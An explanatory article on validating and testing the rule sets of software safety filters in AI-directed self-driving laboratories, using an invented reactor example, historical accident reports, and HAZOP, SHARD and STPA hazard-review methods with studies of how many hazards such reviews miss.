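# How the rules of a laboratory safety filter are validated, tested and changed

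## What the rules are and how they can be wrong

A laboratory safety filter is software that checks each command against written rules before an instrument carries it out, then passes, alters or refuses the command. Engineers also call it a shield or a guard. Filters matter most in self-driving laboratories, where a script or an AI agent plans the experiments, and pumps, heaters and robots perform them, often with nobody in the room to notice that a flask is getting too warm. A script can respond to the heat only if somebody has given it a sensor and a rule.

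People write the rules, or check the ones that software drafts, and they can make mistakes. Even software that applies its rules flawlessly will apply a bad limit if the rules contain one. Trust in a filter therefore depends largely on trust in its rule set, meaning all the conditions, limits and tables that it applies, including its configuration files.

### A reactor with four rules

Picture a small glass reactor with a stirrer. Around it runs a jacket, a hollow shell through which a circulator pumps warm or cold liquid. The reactor already holds reagent A in a solvent. A dosing pump adds reagent B, and the two react and give off heat. The filter for this equipment has four rules:

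1. The temperature rule: the jacket set-point may be at most 60 °C.
2. The dosing rule: the pump may deliver at most 5 mL/min.
3. The stirrer rule: the pump may dose only if the last command to the stirrer was "on".
4. The compatibility rule: no two chemicals that a table lists as incompatible may share a vessel.

The numbers are invented, and nobody should run a real reaction on them.

Suppose a script sends a command to dose B at 4 mL/min for ten minutes. The filter intercepts the command before it reaches the pump and reads the laboratory state, its stored record of vessels, contents, temperatures, doors and devices. The state shows that the last stirrer command was "on" and that the vessel holds A and solvent. The filter then checks the command against the rules. The dosing rate is below the limit of 5 mL/min, the stirrer entry meets its condition, and the table lists no conflict between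 A and B. The temperature rule does not apply because the command does not change the jacket temperature. The filter passes the command, and the pump starts.

At 8 mL/min the dosing rule fails. The filter can refuse the command and send back an error, or it can change the rate. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, takes the second course and makes the smallest change that restores safety. If u_AI is the action that the AI system asked for, the filter computes

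u* = argmin ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the safety constraints,

which means the permitted action closest to the requested one. For a single pump rate the answer is 5 mL/min. That looks harmless until one does the sum: ten minutes at 8 mL/min deliver 80 mL, and ten minutes at 5 mL/min deliver 50. The reaction is now 30 mL short of reagent, and the next step of the script may depend on it. Nudging a robot arm away from a wall is one thing. Quietly editing a recipe is riskier, and for chemistry a plain refusal is often the better verdict.

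Working designs follow the same sequence but have more parts. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the checking into two stages. Before a run starts, the software checks the whole experiment for out-of-range parameters and steps in the wrong order. During the run, it checks each step again against the live laboratory state. For example, it allows a request to heat to 80 °C only if no other job is using the heater and 80 °C is within both the device's safe range and its calibrated range. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) divides the checks among several programs. One checks the emergency-stop state and the limits of the experimental campaign, another verifies that the sample exists, and a third, next to the instrument, enforces a list of approved methods. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) gives a typical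 selection of rules, similar in kind to the four in the example: container volumes, clearances for moving parts, maximum agitation speeds and tables of chemical compatibility.

### Correct rules and complete rule sets

A rule is correct when it does what its author meant and applies the right limit in the right circumstances. A rule set is complete when it covers every hazardous command within a stated scope of equipment, chemicals and operations, so a set can easily be incomplete even if every rule in it is correct.

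Mistakes in the rules lead to missed hazards, where the filter lets an unsafe command through, or false alarms, where it refuses or alters a safe one.

Let c be a command, s the real condition of the laboratory, and ŝ the laboratory state in the filter's memory. Whether c is dangerous depends on s, but the filter can only use ŝ to judge it. A missed hazard occurs when the filter passes a command that is dangerous in s, and a false alarm occurs when it blocks or changes one that is safe in s. Any difference between s and ŝ can cause either mistake, even if every rule is right.

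A filter that refuses everything is complete, because it misses no hazard, but it also allows no chemistry. Any figure for missed hazards should therefore be reported alongside the false alarms. False alarms can also make the lab less safe, because staff who see ten pointless refusals a day will be tempted to switch the filter off.

### How rules fail

The simplest error is a wrong number. If the mixture of A and B begins to decompose at 55 °C, the temperature rule permits the heating it was meant to prevent. A mistake about units can have the same effect and is harder to notice. If the dosing rule compares the number in a command with 5 without checking the unit, and a replacement pump takes its rate in millilitres per second, a command of "4" passes and the pump runs at 240 mL/min, 48 times the intended limit. If the new pump uses millilitres per hour instead, a safe rate of 4 mL/min is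 sent as "240" and the filter refuses it. Real instruments also differ in their units. Yang and colleagues point to centrifuges, some of which take their speed in revolutions per minute and others in multiples of gravity, with a conversion that depends on the rotor. For a rotor of 10 cm radius, a limit of "3000" with no unit could mean 3,000 revolutions per minute, which produces about 1,000 times gravity, or 3,000 times gravity, which needs about 5,200 revolutions per minute.

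A rule can also have the right number but the wrong scope, so that it applies where it should not or fails to apply where it should. For example, the limit of 5 mL/min makes sense for reagent B, whose reaction gives off heat. But the rule was written to cover the pump, whatever it is adding. If the vessel overheats and the same pump must quickly add an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction, the rule still limits it to 5 mL/min.

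Something similar happened in a real plant. IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a chemical-industry safety newsletter from October 1981, describes a batch reactor controlled by a computer. Its programmers had set the computer to leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. The computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had just begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It kept the flow at its low value. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere. Meanwhile, the operators were investigating the oil level, which turned out to be normal. Freezing the controls is often a reasonable response to a fault, but it is dangerous just after the catalyst has been added. The newsletter advises considering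 every fault separately for every operating mode.

The stirrer rule has a different weakness, because it checks only the last command sent to the stirrer. If the coupling has snapped, that command is still "on" but the blades aren't turning, and the filter lets the pump dose B into an unmixed vessel. AIChE's *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018) describes what can follow. In 1993 a German manufacturer added caustic soda to a 36 m³ reactor while the agitator was not running. The batch should have needed cooling, but the unmixed chemicals were barely reacting, so it needed steam to keep warm. When the agitator started, the accumulated material reacted at once. The temperature passed 160 °C, a second heat-producing reaction began, and a relief valve vented 10 m³ of the contents over the surrounding area, including homes. Nobody was injured, and the direct costs came to about 40 million Deutschmarks.

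Replacing the command with a measurement helps, provided it measures the right thing. A speed sensor on the motor still shows a normal speed when the blade has dropped off the shaft. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site with a low-pressure alarm meant to warn that its firefighting water had failed. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure stayed trapped in the line, so the alarm did not sound. It measured pressure correctly, but the site needed to know whether water was available.

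The data a rule uses can also be wrong or out of date. The temperature rule reads a set-point, which is only the target temperature, and the contents of the vessel may be far hotter than the jacket once the reaction is under way. Yang and colleagues cite an incubator manual that advises waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set-point before treating the temperature as stable. They also warn that a sensor with lapsed calibration can keep reporting normal values while the chamber drifts. The compatibility rule relies on the filter's list of what is in each waste bottle, and if a colleague adds leftover solvent by hand without recording it, the list for that bottle is wrong from then on.

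The four rules cannot conflict with one another because they only forbid actions, and several prohibitions can apply at once without demanding opposite things. A conflict becomes possible when a rule requires an action. Suppose a fifth rule says that the inhibitor must be dosed immediately if the contents exceed 70 °C. If the stirrer trips out, so that the state shows it as off, and the temperature then rises above 70 °C, the fifth rule requires the pump to run while the stirrer rule forbids it. Both rules are defensible on their own, so somebody should decide in advance which one takes priority. Otherwise, the outcome in an emergency may depend on which rule comes first in the file.

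A rule set can also be wrong because a rule is missing. The example has an upper limit for the jacket temperature but no lower one. A safety bulletin on the University of Michigan's site (2021) points out that the lower limit is also critical for many reactions, since an overcooled reactor accumulates unreacted material that can later cause an uncontrollable rise in temperature. In the example, a script could set the jacket to 5 °C, dose B at 4 mL/min for an hour, and then warm the jacket to 60 °C with 240 mL of B in the vessel. The filter would pass each command and the sequence as a whole. The four rules also don't cover starting the stirrer, which was the command that released the heat in the German accident.

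The hardest failure to repair is a hazard that the rule language cannot express. A rule language is the stock of quantities and connecting words in which the rules have to be written. The natural rule against the cold-reactor accident would limit the amount of unreacted B in the vessel, but it cannot be written if the laboratory state does not include that amount. A language that examines one command at a time cannot add up how much B has gone in since the stirrer last turned. Yang and colleagues give a biological example. Whether a centrifuge run exposes people to an aerosol depends on whether the rotor is sealed and on what is spinning in it, and the typical device interface reports neither. Writing a missing rule takes an afternoon, but a hazard outside the language calls for a new sensor, a new entry in the laboratory state or a richer language. Until then, something else has to provide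 the protection, such as a physical interlock or a person. Translated rules are also unlikely to close every gap. *LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks, cut unsafe events only from 39.5% to 23.8%.

These kinds of failure overlap. The overheated jacket could be classed as a wrong limit or a wrong quantity, and the choice makes little difference. It matters more that a method for finding one kind of failure may miss another. Carefully rereading the four rules might reveal the missing unit, but it is much less likely to reveal the missing lower limit, because there is no line of text to check.

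### Commands that no rule mentions

How serious a gap in the rules is depends on what the filter does with a command that no rule covers. Suppose the laboratory fits a vacuum pump to the reactor and nobody updates the rule set. A filter that blocks unlisted commands will block every request for vacuum, and a scientist will lose a day. A filter that allows unlisted commands will let the request through, and if the vessel is full of warm solvent, the solvent may boil up into the vacuum line and cause an accident.

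*PUDA* (2026), a control system for self-driving laboratories, uses the refusing approach. An agent can choose a named command and set its parameters, but human-reviewed driver methods move the hardware, and the agent cannot rewrite them during an experiment. The software can check that a command exists before anything reaches an instrument. The approved-method list in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* serves a similar purpose.

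If a filter refuses every command it does not recognise, the people writing its rules have to get the conditions right for each command they permit, which is a finite job. If it allows unrecognised commands, they have to think of every hazardous command in advance, and that list has no natural end. I think refusing by default is therefore easier to defend.

Even with a list of permitted commands, the people who write the rules still have to work out when those commands are dangerous. Refusing unlisted commands by default does not stop a listed command from being sent with a dangerous value or at a dangerous moment. The cold-reactor script, for example, uses only "set jacket" and "dose", which any filter for this reactor must permit. *PUDA* itself assigns device-specific safety limits to drivers, validators, interlocks, laboratory procedure or human review. Refusing a command can also make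 matters worse, as when a reaction is running away and the filter blocks an unlisted "drain" or "cool" command, so the commands that bring equipment to a safe state should be listed first.

### Why completeness needs a stated scope

No rule set covers every hazard in every laboratory, because there is always another solvent, another instrument or another way to connect two tubes. A claim that a rule set is complete can be checked only if it specifies what the rules are meant to cover.

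*Safe-SDL* borrows a term for this from automated driving, the operational design domain: the conditions under which a system is designed to work. It describes the laboratory by a list of numbers x, such as temperatures, pressures, positions and inventories, and defines the permitted region as

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}.

Each cᵢ is one constraint. For the reactor, the temperature rule becomes c₁ = (jacket set-point − 60) and the dosing rule becomes c₂ = (pump rate − 5), and the laboratory is inside the region C as long as neither is positive. One can then try to prove that no permitted command ever leads out of C. But the proof covers only the variables listed in x. If x has no entry for unreacted B, the vessel can still overheat even when the proof is correct.

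A narrow scope keeps the compatibility table small enough to complete. With eight named reagents, it needs a decision on 28 pairs, which two chemists could go through in a morning. A ninth reagent adds eight pairs, and a storeroom of 100 chemicals has 4,950. Even a finished table covers only pairs. Eight reagents also form 56 groups of three, and some mixtures become dangerous only when a third component, such as a catalyst, is present. For the example, an accurate claim might be limited but testable, stating that the rules are complete for one reactor and one pump, for these eight reagents taken in pairs, and for heating, stirring and dosing, with no additions by hand.

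The scope also has to record which protections lie outside the filter. Yang and colleagues observe that many centrifuges have a hardware interlock that prevents them from running with the lid open, regardless of software commands, while other devices only raise an alarm and leave the response to the controlling program. Manufacturers rarely document which protections are built into the hardware. A rule set that relies on the hardware to keep a device from running with its lid open has a gap if the device only raises an alarm.

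### Where control systems went wrong

*Out of control* (2003), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator for safety at work, examines 34 incidents in which control systems failed. Its figures are old but useful for judging how often the written requirements, rather than the equipment or the operators, are at fault. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks down the incidents by the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

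| Phase | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification is a statement of what a system has to do and under what conditions, and a filter's rule set is largely a specification. Specification and design together account for 59% of the cases, which fits the study's conclusion that about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began.

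These numbers deserve some caution because the sample is small. With 34 incidents, one more or fewer in a category changes its share by about three percentage points. Even if the cases were a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of roughly 30% to 60%. They are unlikely to be random, since the booklet was written to raise awareness through incidents that show preventable defects. HSE also states that the analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995, so the systems are older than that. The study covers control systems in general and includes no laboratory filters driven by AI agents. Hindsight may also inflate the share attributed to specifications, because after almost any accident one can say that the specification should have covered what happened. Finally, the study can't be used to estimate what fraction of specifications are bad, because it doesn't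 count the systems that ran for years without trouble.

After all this, only the top of the ranking holds up, where specification has about twice as many cases as the next phase. This matters for a safety filter because software is usually tested by comparing what it does with what its specification requires. A filter that enforces 60 °C as specified, when the right limit was 50 °C, will pass every such test.

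## Expert hazard review with HAZOP and related methods

Somebody has to examine what could go wrong with the reaction itself to find out whether 60 °C is the right limit. Chemical companies often do this with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a process one step at a time and asks what would happen if the step departed from the plan. The people who write a filter's rules use the answers to work out which rules they need, and where the equipment needs a valve or a switch because a rule would be useless.

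ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide from the British Ministry of Defence, traces the method to the chemical company ICI in the early 1960s. ICI had looked at reviews from different parts of the company and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who was in the team. A fixed set of questions was meant to fix this, but later measurements suggest that it only partly did.

### How a HAZOP works

The review starts with choosing a team. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, an introduction by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues for researchers new to the method, calls for an experienced leader and a mix of technical, laboratory and safety specialists, with the viewpoints of the system's designer and user always represented. For the small reactor, the team might be the chemist who devised the reaction, the technician who looks after the pump and circulator, the programmer who maintains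 the filter, and a leader from another group. To foresee the accident, they would need both the chemist's knowledge that B hardly reacts in the cold and the programmer's knowledge that the filter has no lower temperature limit.

The team divides the process into nodes, pieces small enough to discuss one at a time. A node can be a length of pipe, a vessel or a step in a batch procedure. In studies of control systems, it can also be a control loop, according to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy. For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which describes what should happen there and includes numbers.

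The team then applies guide words, of which Mocellin and colleagues list eleven: NO, MORE, LESS, PART OF, AS WELL AS, REVERSE, OTHER THAN, EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER. The team combines each one with a parameter of the node, such as flow, temperature or mixing, and each combination that makes sense is a deviation from the intent. For example, the team discusses "MORE flow" but skips "REVERSE temperature" because it has no meaning.

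For every deviation, the team looks for causes in the hardware, the software, the people and anything outside the laboratory, such as a power cut. It then works out the consequence as if the existing protection were absent. If the team counted a relief valve from the start, for example, it would conclude that overpressure is harmless and might never notice that safety depends on that one valve.

The team lists the safeguards only after this step. Mocellin and colleagues sort safeguards into five kinds. Inherent safeguards remove or reduce the hazard, for example by keeping less reagent on the bench. Spatial safeguards put distance between people and the hazard. Passive safeguards, such as a tray under the reactor, work without moving or being switched on. Active safeguards detect a problem and respond to it. Procedural safeguards rely on people following instructions. A filter rule is an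 active safeguard, so it can fail in ways that a passive one cannot.

The team judges the remaining risk by how often the event might happen and how bad it would be, and records an action if the risk is too high. Mocellin and colleagues recommend starting each action with a verb such as "install" or "investigate", because an action that begins with "consider" is complete as soon as somebody has considered it. They also warn against redesigning the equipment during the meeting. The team's job is to find problems, which the process owner must then solve and track until each one is closed.

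### The dosing step of the reactor

The reactor example needs a few more invented numbers before a team could review it. Suppose the flask holds 500 mL to the brim, has a working limit of 450 mL and already contains 200 mL of A in solvent. The design intent of the dosing step is to add 40 mL of B from its own bottle at 4 mL/min, with the stirrer turning and the contents at about 40 °C, so that B reacts as it is added. Part of the worksheet might look like this.

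| No. | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | NO mixing when dosing starts | Stirrer coupling has snapped, last command is still "on" | B collects unmixed and may react all at once later | Stirrer rule, which checks only the command | New rule: dose only if measured torque shows that the blades are moving liquid |
| D2 | NO mixing partway through | Stirrer trips in the fourth minute | As for D1 | None, because the filter has already passed the command | Hardware: relay that cuts power to the pump when torque drops |
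| D3 | LESS temperature | Script sets the jacket to 5 °C | Unreacted B accumulates and reacts on warming | None | New rule: dose only if the contents measure at least 35 °C |
| D4 | MORE temperature | Circulator stops during the dose | Contents overheat | Temperature rule, which limits only the set-point | Hardware: independent thermal switch that stops the pump |
| D5 | MORE volume | Script doses at 5 mL/min for an hour | 300 mL of B fills the flask to the brim | None | New rule: recorded contents plus requested dose may not exceed 450 mL |
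| D6 | OTHER THAN B | Somebody connects the wrong bottle | Unplanned reaction | Compatibility rule, which trusts the recorded name | Hardware: fitting that accepts only the bottle for B |
| D7 | REVERSE flow | Gas pressure pushes liquid back up the dosing line | A reaches the stock of B and reacts there | None | Hardware: non-return valve |
| D8 | LESS flow | Air bubble in the tubing | 35 mL arrives instead of 40, and the yield falls | None | Accepted risk |

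D1 and D2 describe the same broken stirrer a few minutes apart, but they need different protection. In D1 the filter has not yet passed the dosing command, so it can use a torque reading to refuse the dose. In D2 it has already passed a ten-minute command and has nothing left to check. Splitting the dose into twenty half-minute commands would give the filter more chances to refuse, but a relay wired to the pump reacts sooner and keeps working if the filter crashes.

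A little arithmetic shows why D3 deserves a rule. If n moles of B react at once and no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

ΔT = n·ΔH / (m·c),

where ΔH is the heat released per mole, m the mass of the contents and c their specific heat capacity. Suppose B is a 5 mol/L solution and releases 120 kJ/mol. The planned 40 mL then contains 0.2 mol and releases 24 kJ. With 240 g of liquid at 2 kJ per kilogram per kelvin, the rise is 50 °C. Spread over the planned ten minutes, the same 24 kJ amounts to 40 W, which a jacket might carry away without trouble. If all of B sits unreacted in the cold until the script warms the flask to 60 °C, the contents could reach about 110 °C.

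The thermal switch in D4 depends on the rule from D3. Stopping the pump stops the heating only if the B already in the flask has reacted. If 30 mL of B is still unreacted, the temperature will climb even after the switch cuts off the supply. The 35 °C rule is also only a proxy for the amount of unreacted B. If the catalyst is missing, B could accumulate at 40 °C without violating the rule.

The three new rules differ considerably in what they require. The volume rule only has to add figures that the filter already stores. The temperature rule needs a thermometer in the liquid, and the mixing rule needs a torque sensor and a new entry in the laboratory state. Basing the mixing rule on the last stirrer command, which is already available, would avoid this work but reintroduce D1.

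### Tracing rules to deviations

People can use the numbers in the first column to trace a hazard from the meeting to the filter and back. Mocellin and colleagues include a reference column so that later analyses can cite individual entries. A laboratory can put the same number beside the corresponding rule in its rule file. Every deviation should then be linked to at least one rule, hardware safeguard or accepted risk, and every rule to at least one deviation. SMOF, a method from robotics, turns HAZOP results into rules that software can verify.

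An entry with no match on the other side is an orphan. The example has one orphan, the dosing rule, which sets a limit of 5 mL/min. It does not match D5, because D5 concerns volume, which a limit on the rate does not control. The new mixing rule and the old stirrer rule both match D1, the temperature rule matches D4, and the compatibility rule matches D6.

An orphan rule may protect against something the team overlooked, it may be left over from equipment that has been removed, or it may never have been about safety (perhaps the 5 mL/min limit reduced wear on the pump tubing). It would be rash to delete the rule before finding out which. Here the team forgot to discuss MORE flow. A ninth row would record that the pump can deliver B faster than the jacket can remove the heat. At 5 mL/min, B releases 3 kJ a minute, or 50 W. If the jacket can remove 60 W at the working temperature, the rule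 is justified and has a modest margin. If the jacket can remove only 45 W, the limit is too high, and the team has found an error by tracing that it could not have found by comparing the filter with its own rules.

Orphan deviations are usually more urgent, because each one is a known hazard with no known protection. Some exist because nobody wrote the rule. Others are harder to spot because the worksheet looks finished. For example, D7 lists a non-return valve that everyone assumes is in place, but nobody has ordered it yet. The link should therefore lead to a part that somebody has installed and tested, not to an action in the minutes.

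An accepted risk needs a record of who accepted it and why. D8 is acceptable because a low yield harms nobody, but that reason no longer holds if a later step adds something that reacts violently with leftover A. Mocellin and colleagues call for updating and revalidating a HAZOP as knowledge and processes change, and the next team can use the recorded reason to decide what to check.

Complete tracing shows that the laboratory has dealt with everything on the team's list, but not that the list is complete. The team added the ninth row only because an old rule happened to cover a hazard missing from the list. The cold-reactor hazard had no rule, so if the team had skipped LESS temperature, there would have been no orphan rule to reveal the omission.

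### Reviewing software and controllers

The original HAZOP guide words work well for liquids in pipes but need some adjustment for software, and engineers have long been adapting them. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) mentions computer HAZOP (CHAZOP), from 1991, and a version for programmable electronics, from 1993. A computer HAZOP examines what happens when a controller, one of its subsystems or its power supply fails.

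A later variant is Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). Its users follow information as it moves between components and apply five guide words to it. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) define them roughly as follows in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Omission means that a service never arrives, and commission means that one arrives when it isn't needed. Early and late can refer to the clock or to the order of events. Value means that the content is wrong.

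The same words work on the filter itself. It receives readings and gives verdicts, and both can deviate.

| Guide word | A reading that the filter uses | A verdict that the filter gives |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The torque sensor goes silent and the filter keeps using the last value | The filter crashes, and the pump driver treats silence as permission |
| Commission | A simulator left running after a test supplies readings for the real reactor | The filter sends one "pass" twice, and the pump delivers 80 mL |
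| Early | The filter reads the thermometer before it has settled | The pump gets permission before the stirrer has reached speed |
| Late | The temperature entry is ten minutes old | A passed command waits in a queue while the flask cools |
| Value | The probe has drifted and reads 38 °C when the contents are at 28 °C | The filter cuts the rate to 5 mL/min, but the pump takes the number as 5 mL/s |

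A review of the chemistry would reveal few of these failures, and most of them call for changes to the filter's software instead of new limits. Each reading needs a time stamp and a maximum age, after which the filter stops using it. A "pass" should be valid only once. If the filter doesn't respond, the pump driver should refuse every command except the few the laboratory reserves for bringing equipment to a safe state.

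If part of the filter is a trained model, some causes date from the model's development. Qi and colleagues apply guide words at three levels: the whole system, the steps by which people develop the model, and the layers inside it. In their case study of an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock, low prediction accuracy could result from people mislabelling the training data. A laboratory that used a camera and an image classifier to decide whether liquid was moving would face the same problem, and D1 would gain a cause from months before the experiment.

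Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from control instead of from a process step. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe five steps. The analysts name the accidents they want to prevent, draw the controllers and the feedback between them, identify unsafe control actions, work out how each could come about, and derive safety requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

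1. Nobody gives it when the system needs it.
2. Somebody gives it when it causes a hazard.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Dosing B while the stirrer is stopped is an example of the second, and dosing for an hour is an example of the fourth, so for the "dose" command STPA mostly finds the same deviations as the worksheet. For the "cool" command, it finds one that the worksheet misses, because the worksheet covers only the dosing step. A script that switches off the circulator as soon as dosing ends stops cooling too soon, because the last of the B is still reacting. A rule that keeps the stirrer and circulator running for, say, thirty minutes after the last dose would cover this case.

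The filter's own "refuse" is also a control action. If the filter fails to refuse, a dangerous command gets through, and if it refuses at the wrong moment, it can block the inhibitor during a runaway reaction. When analysts look for the causes of such mistakes, they repeatedly trace them to the filter's information about the laboratory state. The filter permits the dose because the stirrer blades are recorded as turning, so analysts then ask where that record came from and how old it is.

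Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA on a two-armed robot meant to support patients during breast X-rays. With clinicians and patient representatives, they first mapped the whole procedure, including the checks that must succeed before the robot may move on. Many of the hazards they identified could arise with every component working, through mismatched timing, premature actions or misread system state. They then turned the hazards into requirements that rely less on people acting at exactly the right time. The study has no accident record to compare its list with, so the number of hazards the two methods missed is unknown. The researchers also point out that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design the analysts saw.

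Nancy Leveson, who originated STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that HAZOP and other tools of its generation rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, now that so much depends on computers. The stirrer example partly supports her, because a filter and a pump that both work correctly can still dose into unstirred liquid. However, that hazard also appeared in the HAZOP worksheet. For a filter, it is sensible to use HAZOP on the chemistry and STPA on the commands, and to see what each adds.

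### Lighter reviews and a laboratory case

A full HAZOP takes time that research groups rarely have. Mocellin and colleagues consider it untenable for master's students, whose degrees last less than two years, to carry out an iterative study with dozens of revisions and several hundred hours of meetings and technician time. Researchers also change reagents and conditions constantly, and Mocellin and colleagues recommend a less onerous review for such changes.

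The usual lighter option is a what-if review, in which people who know the equipment ask questions such as "What if the bottle of B runs dry?" and write down the answers. It is quick but depends heavily on someone thinking of the right question. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), reviewers go through the equipment part by part and work out how each could fail and what would follow. An FMEA of the stirrer would probably identify the snapped coupling within minutes. FMEA could easily miss the cold reactor, because no part has failed and the jacket cools to 5 °C exactly as scripted.

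Reviewers of a new filter have limited time, so it seems reasonable for them to do a full HAZOP of only the few steps that release heat or gas, and a what-if review of the rest. They can then use FMEA to check the sensors and relays that the rules depend on.

In *Addressing Safety and Risk Mitigation in Academic Laboratories*, Gasparotto, Grainca and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed the hazards of a real laboratory apparatus for Fischer-Tropsch synthesis, which turns hydrogen and carbon monoxide into hydrocarbons over a hot catalyst, here at 150 to 350 °C and about 20 bar. They first drew up an interaction matrix, a grid that pairs substances, materials and conditions to reveal incompatibilities, as the compatibility table does for the small reactor. Then they divided the apparatus into four nodes (mixing, reaction, separation and analysis) and carried out a HAZOP. For the worst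 scenarios they added a layer of protection analysis, which works out how much independent protection each one still needs.

The apparatus already had a fume hood and a pressure safety valve, but the team still listed five high-risk deviations with no protection. These were excess flow in the mixing section; excess temperature, low pressure and power failure in the reaction section; and excess pressure in the separator. Human error could start three of them, and system failure could start the other two.

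The team proposed mostly hardware remedies. An interlock would shut off the furnace if the reactor became too hot. A backup supply would start automatically after a power failure. Pressure gauges had failed repeatedly and misled the operators, so the team proposed using three and accepting a reading when any two agreed. The team concluded that the safeguards against low pressure and loss of power needed to meet safety integrity level 3, which means cutting the risk at least a thousandfold in the standard the team adapted.

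A software filter would have contributed little to this list. It could refuse an excessive temperature set-point, but only if the set-point passed through the filter on its way to the furnace. It could not supply power during an outage, and someone could cause the excess flow by opening a manual valve, which sends no command for the filter to inspect. A laboratory that reviews its filter without the surrounding equipment could easily overlook four of these five scenarios.

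Gasparotto and colleagues found that published HAZOPs of laboratory equipment were scarce and mostly generic. Their own study covers the chemistry but doesn't include a filter. The mammography study covers commands and timing but involves no chemistry. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Those systems include cars, ships, drones, cranes and a smart television, but no chemistry laboratory. None of these works is a HAZOP of a filter for an AI-directed laboratory, so a team that wants one should expect to build its worksheet from parts of these studies.

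### How much hazard reviews miss

Researchers have measured the gaps in two main ways, by comparing a review with real accidents and by comparing it with another review.

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. For each contributing cause, they judged whether it would have been identified by a plant-wide analysis using HAZOP, FMEA or one of two methods that concentrate on human action and management. By this measure, the methods would have identified 55% of the contributing causes overall, including 66% of those involving physical equipment, 49% of those involving human action, and 33% of those involving management and information.

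The evaluators based these scores on their opinion of what a review would have found and did not check the minutes of actual meetings. The scores may be too high, because knowing how an accident happened makes its causes look obvious, or too low, because a good team on site might know things that an incident report leaves out. The plants were also from the 1980s and had far less software than an automated laboratory has today.

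The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. The old methods were therefore weak where a filter is most exposed, because a filter can misdiagnose the process too, for example by treating the stirrer as turning when it isn't.

Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had already used both kinds of comparison on HAZOP and on a method for analysing manual work. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports his figures for HAZOP. It found 89% of the hazards within its scope that at least one of the methods had found, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. The gap makes sense because accident reports can include hazards that every method missed, which the first comparison leaves out.

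Different analysts also disagreed. Agreement on hazards reached 100% in only one of three HAZOP experiments, and it fell as low as 50% when Suokas included the deviations and standing conditions behind the hazards. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Suokas traced many omissions to the way people search. A HAZOP is more like a heuristic than an algorithm, because guide words only prompt the analysts, who still have to think of the hazards themselves.

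Caseley and colleagues compared two complete teams from contractors that the British Ministry of Defence had hired to develop competing designs for the same vehicle-mounted equipment, under the same safety standard. Both teams used HAZOP together with checklists and past experience, and they spent almost the same time on related safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours. Halfway through, one had identified 46 hazards and the other 40, but only 22 appeared on both lists. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

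From such an overlap one can estimate how many hazards both teams missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and see how many tags turn up in the next catch. If the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards and share N₁₂, the estimated total is

N = N₁·N₂ / N₁₂.

At the halfway point, this gives 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84 hazards, of which the two teams together had found 64. By the end, the teams' lists contained 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimate had dropped to 47, and the combined list contained 46. Each team alone had found about 86% of the estimated total.

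The improvement is encouraging but probably overstates the teams' performance. Some of the early disagreement came from differences between the two designs, and the first lists also covered optional features that the project later dropped. More importantly, the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones, the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. Two teams using the same methods and the same standard are likely to miss the same hazards. The teams also gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards. In two cases, one contractor rated a hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic", though differences in design explained most of the large gaps.

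A small laboratory can still use the method. Suppose two chemists review the dosing step separately, and one finds 12 deviations and the other 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14 of an estimated total of 15, though more than one could still be missing. If they had only 3 in common, they would have found 19 of an estimated 40, and it would be too early to write the rules.

Practitioners' explanations for the misses fit these results. Primatech's list of HAZOP's weaknesses, drawn from a critique of the method, includes compound deviations, the spread of a deviation from one part of a system to another, and chemical reactivity. Compound deviations are missed partly because there are so many of them. The nine deviations of the dosing step form 36 pairs, and a team that has spent all morning on the nine will not go through the pairs. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the leader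 chiefly responsible for the quality of a review but adds that a badly organised company can spoil it too. Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal structure can give people a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive.

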